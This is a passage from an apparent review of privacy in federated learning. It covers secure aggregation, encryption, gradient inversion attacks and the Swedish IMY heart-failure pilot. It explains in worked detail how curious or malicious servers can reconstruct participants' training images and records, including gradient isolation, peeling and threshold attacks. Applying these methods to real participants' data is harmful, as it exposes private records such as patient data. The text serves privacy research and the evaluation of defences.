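The tests described here did not include attacks designed to defeat any of these four defences. This is a large gap because *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) warns that an attacker who knows the details can easily bypass many existing defences. The small losses of accuracy are encouraging, but it is too early to say that targeted noise protects data with less damage to accuracy than calibrated noise does.

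### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel out when the updates are summed. Suppose participants A, B and C have the values 5, 3 and 4, and keep only the last two digits of every result. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. A and B choose 62, A and C choose 17, and B and C choose 80.

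| Participant | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 62 + 17 | 84 |
| B | 3 − 62 + 80 | 21 |
| C | 4 − 17 − 80 = −93 | 7 |

C sends 7 because −93 + 100 = 7. The server adds the three messages to get 112 and keeps the last two digits, 12, which is the correct total. Each message by itself is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the server learns nothing from it about that participant's value.

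In practice, participants do this for every entry of the update. If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its random numbers no longer cancel. Phones therefore give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand, and the remaining phones can combine these pieces to remove the leftover numbers.

Zhu and colleagues considered cryptography the most secure defence, but objected that secure aggregation works only with integers and so does not suit most image networks. This is easy to fix, because a participant can multiply a gradient entry such as 0.0237 by 10,000 and send 237, and the server can divide the sum by 10,000 afterwards.

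### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the system Phong and colleagues proposed, the participants share a secret key that the server does not have. Each participant encrypts its gradient, the server combines the encrypted gradients, and the participants decrypt the updated model. The server cannot read the gradients or the model, so it cannot use them to reconstruct the training data.

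Zhu and colleagues pointed out that encrypting gradients with a key shared by all participants protects only against the server. Any participant who intercepts another's encrypted gradient can decrypt it with the shared key, and a participant who cooperates with the server can read everyone's gradients. Adding a separate layer of encryption between each participant and the server stops participants from reading gradients they intercept, but doesn't stop a participant from cooperating with the server.

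Encryption can also make gradients much larger. In Paillier encryption, a common method for adding encrypted numbers, a 2,048-bit key turns each number into 4,096 bits. That is 128 times the size of an unencrypted 32-bit gradient entry, although participants can reduce the increase by packing several entries into one encrypted number. Unlike noise, encryption doesn't make the model less accurate, apart from the effect of small rounding errors.

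### What the sum and the model still reveal

Encryption hides the individual updates but not their sum. Huang and colleagues point out that a server can run gradient inversion on the sum it receives from secure aggregation. If 32 participants each send the gradient of one image, the sum has the same information as the gradient of a batch of 32. In their tests without a defence, batches of 16 and 32 had the same average LPIPS score (0.45) and the same score for the best reconstruction (0.18). Doubling the number of participants may therefore not protect the most exposed person. The attacker in these tests knew the labels and batch statistics, which would be harder to obtain from a sum.

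Even if encryption prevents the server from reading the summed gradients, participants can still attack the sum because they receive the updated model. If there are only two participants, encryption gives them no protection from each other.

A malicious server might also be able to isolate one participant's gradient from the sum. It could send the victim a normal model and everyone else a model in which every neuron of one ReLU layer is inactive. Inactive neurons have a δ of zero, so the summed gradient for that layer's weights would be the victim's alone. Participants could prevent this by checking that they all received the same model.

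The finished model can also leak training data. Encryption during training doesn't change what a language model memorises, and anyone who later obtains the model can look for the memorised data. Pruning and secret classifiers don't provably limit this leak either. Differentially private training does, which is why Kairouz and colleagues combine it with encryption by having participants jointly add noise under secure aggregation.

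## Whether the attack works in realistic training

Noise is worth adding only if gradients would leak private data without it. The 2019 reviewers had doubts about whether they would, and later researchers have tested this by giving the attacker less help and by attacking more modern networks. Several conclude that an honest-but-curious server would recover very little. But two attacks published in 2026 recovered large batches of training data exactly, one without tampering by the server.

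### Withholding batch statistics and labels

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch. With a standard deviation of 2, for example, a value of 5 becomes 1 if the batch mean is 3, but 2 if the mean is 1. An attacker who uses the wrong mean or variance therefore computes the wrong gradient, even from the correct image.

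Huang and colleagues noticed that the code released by Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker the exact statistics of the private batch, which participants don't need to share. They repeated the attack with only the averages over all the training data. Using these averages in place of the batch's own statistics gave poor images. Calculating the statistics from the dummy images and keeping them close to the averages worked much better with 16 CIFAR-10 images, though some details were missing. With a single ImageNet photograph, the result was unrecognisable.

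The attacker had also known the labels. An attacker can often work out which classes occur in a batch, but not how many images belong to each, and a batch of 16 images from ten classes must include repeats. When the attack had to search for the labels as well, the reconstructed images were worse.

Some of the attack's success therefore came from information that participants can withhold. But shallow networks often don't use batch normalisation, and an attacker may be able to work out the missing statistics. Participants often send the server a running average, which by default is 90% the old average and 10% the current batch's value. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues point out in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) that the server already knows the old average, because it sent that average to the participants. If the old mean was 2.0 and the participant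 returns 2.1, the batch had a mean of 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0.

### Three kinds of attack

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, compared three kinds of attack: those that search for matching data, as DLG does, those that use a generative network, and analytic attacks, which calculate the data with algebra. They considered searching the most practical because it needs no extra help, but its results were unsatisfactory, and they got worse with larger batches, higher resolution, repeated labels and further training. The generative attacks depended on a ready-made generator, a collection of similar data or a network with sigmoid activations. The analytic attacks worked well, but Guo and colleagues counted only those in which the server alters the model, which they thought participants could easily detect.

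They also proved an upper limit on the error of a search, which grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of pixels. Their experiments are better evidence than this proof that large batches make the attack harder. The limit applies to the total length of the error over all pixels, which grows at the same rate even if the error per pixel stays constant. The proof also assumes that the attacker's objective is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is not generally true for deep networks.

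Local training steps seem to protect some tasks much better than others. Guo and colleagues found that federated averaging on its own resists search attacks, which would be reassuring for systems like Google's, but the earlier attack on handwritten characters still recovered about two thirds of the images after ten local passes.

They advise people to avoid sigmoid activations, to use complicated networks, large batches and several local steps, and to check the model for tampering. They write that people who do this can use federated learning without worrying about current attacks. This reassurance does not cover analytic attacks by an honest server.

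### A probe for modern vision networks

Valadi and colleagues, who revised their study in 2026, tested modern vision networks against an honest-but-curious server. They mostly gave the attacker favourable conditions: a single image, a single training step and known labels. If a search fails under these conditions, either the gradient lacks the necessary information or the search got lost. To help tell these apart, they built a probe that uses the true image:

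1. Draw a straight line from random noise to the true image.
2. At points along the line, take a small step towards the image and measure how much closer the gradients get.
3. From the same point, take ten steps of the same length in random directions.
4. Count how often the best random step does better than the step towards the image.

A score near 0 means that matching the gradient leads towards the image. If a step towards the image were no better than a random one, the best of ten random steps would beat it 10 times out of 11, giving a score of about 0.91. The probe needs about 4,000 gradient computations, while a single run of the attack takes about 10,000 steps, each requiring more computation than one gradient.

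Valadi and colleagues applied the attack to three object detectors, networks that find and label the objects in a photograph. Batch normalisation uses the current image's statistics in training mode and fixed statistics in inference mode.

| Detector | Score in training mode | Score in inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 |

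The results of the full attacks matched these scores. In training mode, the attacks on all three detectors produced only noise or faint colour. In inference mode, the attack recovered a faint but visible outline of the image from YOLOv8-nano but still failed on the other two. It worked on YOLOv8-nano only in double-precision arithmetic, because the distance between the gradients varied by about one part in ten billion along the whole line. Testing in ordinary precision would have made this network wrongly appear resistant. Participants don't normally train YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, so this leak is unlikely in practice.

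Valadi and colleagues then attacked five classifiers trained on full-size ImageNet photographs. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture only from Swin-T, a transformer, and recovered only noise when a second image was added to the batch. SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T leaked traces of colour, and MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 leaked almost nothing.

Small design choices greatly affected whether the attack worked. SwinV2-T resisted it with full-size photographs but leaked training images when its first layers were adapted to small CIFAR-10 pictures. A ResNet-18 that normalises values before each convolution was vulnerable in training mode, but one that normalises them afterwards resisted. Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable in modern, performance-optimised vision networks, even with one image per batch.

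### How far the negative results reach

The ImageNet tests only weakly support this conclusion. Each setting used one target image (the ResNet-18 test used a batch of 16), and Valadi and colleagues chose the ImageNet photograph because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. Another photograph might have leaked more from the other networks. The probe could not support the result either, because on full-size photographs it gave every network a score of 0, including those that resisted the attack. Random steps were too weak to compete at that resolution.

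Even on small images, some failures are hard to interpret. ViT-B/16 scored 0.09 on the probe and ConvNeXt-T scored 0.01, so matching the gradient led towards the image, but the attacks still failed. Valadi and colleagues suspect that many images fit these gradients about equally well. That is plausible, but a better search might also succeed, as it did when Geiping and colleagues replaced the optimiser in the 2019 attack.

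The measure of success was also partly subjective. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that SSIM distinguishes the results poorly and that they relied partly on looking at the pictures. In the ResNet-18 tests, they judged reconstructions from one version meaningful at an SSIM of 0.040 and reconstructions from the other empty at 0.041.

Valadi and colleagues tested only images, and their conclusion excludes malicious servers and attackers with learned priors. The exclusion of priors matters because GradViT, an attack they cite, used one to reconstruct 224 × 224 images from vision transformers. Its developers found these networks more vulnerable than convolutional ones. Valadi and colleagues also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution pictures, which resemble the set-ups they found vulnerable. Their results therefore offer some reassurance to a company training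 a modern object detector, but not to a hospital training a small network on scans.

### Peeling a batch apart

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) describes an analytic attack that an honest-but-curious server can carry out. It applies to networks that start with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the image exactly. Many earlier attacks of this type stopped when no such neurons were left. The new attack subtracts each recovered image's contribution from the gradient, which can leave other neurons with only one unrecovered image.

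Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in image A and 0.6 in image B. Only A activates the first neuron, whose gradient entries are −0.06 for that pixel's weight and −0.3 for the bias. Dividing the weight entry by the bias entry gives 0.2, the value from image A. Both images activate the second neuron, whose entries are −0.14 and −0.3, so the same division gives 0.47, a blend of the two values. The server then runs A through its own copy of the model and calculates that A contributed −0.02 and −0.1 to these entries. Subtracting those contributions leaves −0.12 and −0.2, and dividing again gives 0.6, the value from image B.

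To calculate A's contribution, the server needs A's label. It tries every label and keeps the one whose predicted bias gradient matches the one it received. A blend of images doesn't match the gradient for any label, so the server can use the same check to determine whether a recovered image is genuine. The check also removes the difficulty with repeated labels that Huang and colleagues found.

The attack needs at least one neuron that only one image in the batch activates. This can happen because the images in a dataset have a lot in common, so a neuron whose weights point away from the average image responds only to unusual ones. If each image in a batch of 100 instead had an independent 50% chance of activating a neuron, the probability of exactly one doing so would be about 10⁻²⁸. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 61 images over five rounds (17, 18, 13, 10 and 3) before stalling.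 The images it recovered first were darker and less typical than the rest, which again suggests that unusual records are the most exposed.

The table shows the average share of each batch that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered without altering the model.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
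| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| Phone motion sensors (HARUS) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The ImageNet results are striking because the attack recovers exact copies of images, with the right labels. However, the passive tests used random starting weights, although the abstract describes the target as "an honestly trained network". The attack may work less well later in training, when gradients are smaller and different neurons respond. Participants also sent the gradient of a single step, from a network with two layers and 1,000 neurons in the first. Developers would rarely choose such a network for ImageNet photographs. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave networks with convolutional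 first layers to future work.

### Malicious servers and tables of records

A malicious server can make the network easier to attack by inserting a layer that exposes the input, choosing weights that make each neuron respond to only a few examples, or making one person's gradient much larger than everyone else's. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested a version of their attack in which the server changes the biases of the first layer. With batches of 300 ImageNet photographs, this raised the share recovered from 11.9% to 98.0%, and the server needed no data of its own.

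*No More Guessing*, published in April 2026, describes a malicious-server attack aimed mainly at tables of records. Tables may have seemed safer than images partly because attackers can't judge by eye whether a reconstructed row of numbers is right. This attack checks each reconstruction with algebra instead.

The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. The weights turn each record into a score, and the bias sets the threshold a score must exceed to activate the neuron. Suppose three people have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A neuron with a threshold of 0.4 is active for the last two, and one with a threshold of 0.6 is active only for the last. The server rescales the two neurons' gradients and subtracts one from the other, which leaves only the contribution of the person with 0.5. It then recovers that person's record by division. If several people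 fall between two thresholds, the server adds more thresholds there in the next round. It then compares the gradients from the two rounds to check whether it has separated everyone.

In a test on 2,048 census records from one participant, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and produced no false ones. An older attack needed 20 rounds, and after four rounds it had about 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, which the attacker could not tell apart.

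As Guo and colleagues argue, participants could detect attacks like this one. A thousand neurons with identical weights would be obvious to anyone who inspected the model. But *No More Guessing* assumes that participants trust the server and don't check. Hospitals could inspect each model before training, but most phone users can't, and the company that runs the server often also writes the software on the phone.

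### Why the results differ

The studies tested very different situations.

| | Valadi and colleagues | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, passive attack | *No More Guessing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Honest but curious | Honest but curious | Malicious |
| Network | Mostly modern vision networks | Two fully connected layers, random weights | Three fully connected layers, weights chosen by the attacker |
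| Data | Images | Images and sensor records | Mainly tables of records |
| Batch | Mostly one image | 64 to 1,024 examples | All of a participant's data |
| Method | Search | Algebra | Algebra over several rounds |

The first layer probably explains most of the disagreement. The exact attacks need a fully connected first layer, while modern vision networks start by applying the same weights to many parts of the image, so division returns only a mixture of those parts. The exact attacks therefore don't disprove what Valadi and colleagues found for modern vision networks. The failed searches also provide little evidence about a hospital that trains a fully connected network on patient records, a common choice for tabular data.

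Batch size affected the search attack more because it has to find every pixel of every image at once. On Swin-T, it failed with a batch of two images. The peeling attack can recover one image at a time, so it could handle batches of 128 as long as some neurons responded to only one image.

All the main tests used the gradient of a single step. Peeling requires the server to recalculate each image's contribution exactly, which it can't do after several local steps unless it has the intermediate parameters. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have not yet extended their attack to federated averaging. The case for protecting gradients is therefore strongest when participants send a gradient at every step, especially from fully connected networks.

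### Whether the exact attacks tolerate noise

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did not test their attack with noise, and *No More Guessing* describes performance under privacy protections as "largely unexplored". But a rough calculation suggests that very little noise would stop the peeling attack in its published form.

With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 classes, the second layer's starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.03. In a batch of 128, each image counts for 1/128 of the gradient, so an image that activates a neuron alone adds about 0.0003 to its bias gradient. Even if the attacker knew the bias gradient exactly, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 on the weight gradient would cause a typical pixel error as large as the whole brightness range. Keeping the error below a tenth of that range would require noise with a standard deviation below 0.00003, while the weakest noise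 in the 2019 test had one of 0.01. Errors would also build up as the attacker subtracted inexact images, and the checks for genuine images would stop matching.

A better attack could tolerate more noise by combining neurons. If an image activates 500 neurons and the attacker somehow knew everything else about the batch, the formula for a wide layer gives a typical error of σ/(√500 × 0.0003). When the noise σ is 0.0003, that error is about 0.04, so the gradient would still contain the information, although the published attack could not use it. When σ is 0.01, the error is about 1.5, and even this attacker would need a prior to learn much from a single gradient.

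In the 2019 test, noise at that level lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, though on a different network. Weak noise may therefore be enough to protect participants who send gradients of large batches. It would not protect a single image, because without the division by 128, the same noise would leave this attacker with an error of only about 1%. A server could also combine gradients from many rounds.

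The threshold method in *No More Guessing* is similarly sensitive to noise. It treats a gap between thresholds as empty when the difference between two gradients is zero, and noise would almost always make that difference nonzero. But a malicious server can overcome ad hoc noise by enlarging the gradients, for example by multiplying the weights after the first layer by 100, so participants would still need calibrated noise.

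### The Swedish hospital pilot

In 2022, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital asked Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, whether they could lawfully use federated learning. The two healthcare providers wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. According to IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), each planned to train the model on its own patient records and share only the model's weights, through a central server. They did not use real personal data in the project.

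IMY examined whether one provider could extract the other's patient data from the combined model. It analysed two attacks, but not gradient inversion by the server. In a membership inference attack, a provider uses its own patients' records to learn how the model responds to records it was trained on, then tests other possible records. With only two participants, any training record that isn't the provider's own must belong to the other provider.

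In a model inversion attack, the provider starts with an invented patient and changes details such as age and length of stay until the model predicts almost certain readmission. IMY reasoned that such a patient was probably in the training data. This inference is doubtful, because a good model should predict a high risk for any sufficiently ill patient, whether or not that patient exists. Melis and colleagues found the same weakness in the attack that generated a typical face. The membership attack is a stronger basis for IMY's concern.

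The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a few weeks of work. IMY concluded that obtaining the other party's data would be "possible, albeit cumbersome". It therefore treated sharing the weights as a disclosure of personal data, which needs a legal basis. Patient data is generally secret under Swedish law, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied. It said its conclusion did not cover all forms of federated learning, and suggested simpler models, less training and differential privacy as possible ways to reduce the risk.

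Valadi and colleagues write that the project was not extended as a result, despite its potential to improve care. Most of them work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software, and one works at AI Sweden, which supported the pilot. IMY reported that the participants were very positive about the guidance and found it useful for their continued work on AI in healthcare.

Valadi and colleagues use the case to show why realistic tests of gradient inversion matter. But their results would probably not have changed IMY's answer, because the pilot used patient records, not images, and the attacker IMY considered was another participant with access to the trained model. Encrypting the updates would not have protected the two providers from each other. Differential privacy would have addressed the risk directly, though perhaps with a considerable loss of accuracy with only two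 providers.

IMY has since recommended, in *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025), that the government increase funding for privacy-enhancing techniques, among which it lists differential privacy, encryption and federated analysis. It also calls for clearer guidance, because legal uncertainty discourages innovation. A report to the Swedish government, *SOU 2026:44* (2026), similarly lists federated learning among techniques that minimise the use of data. Valadi and colleagues see a shift in the Swedish position, but it looks more like a change of emphasis than a reversal, since IMY had already suggested in 2023 that federated learning might be acceptable with better protection.

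### Known thefts

No one seems to have publicly documented a theft of real training data through gradient inversion. In the studies above, the researchers attacked simulated participants whose data they already had. The lack of documented cases is some reason to think such thefts are uncommon, but it is weak evidence, because participants can't detect an attack by an honest-but-curious server.
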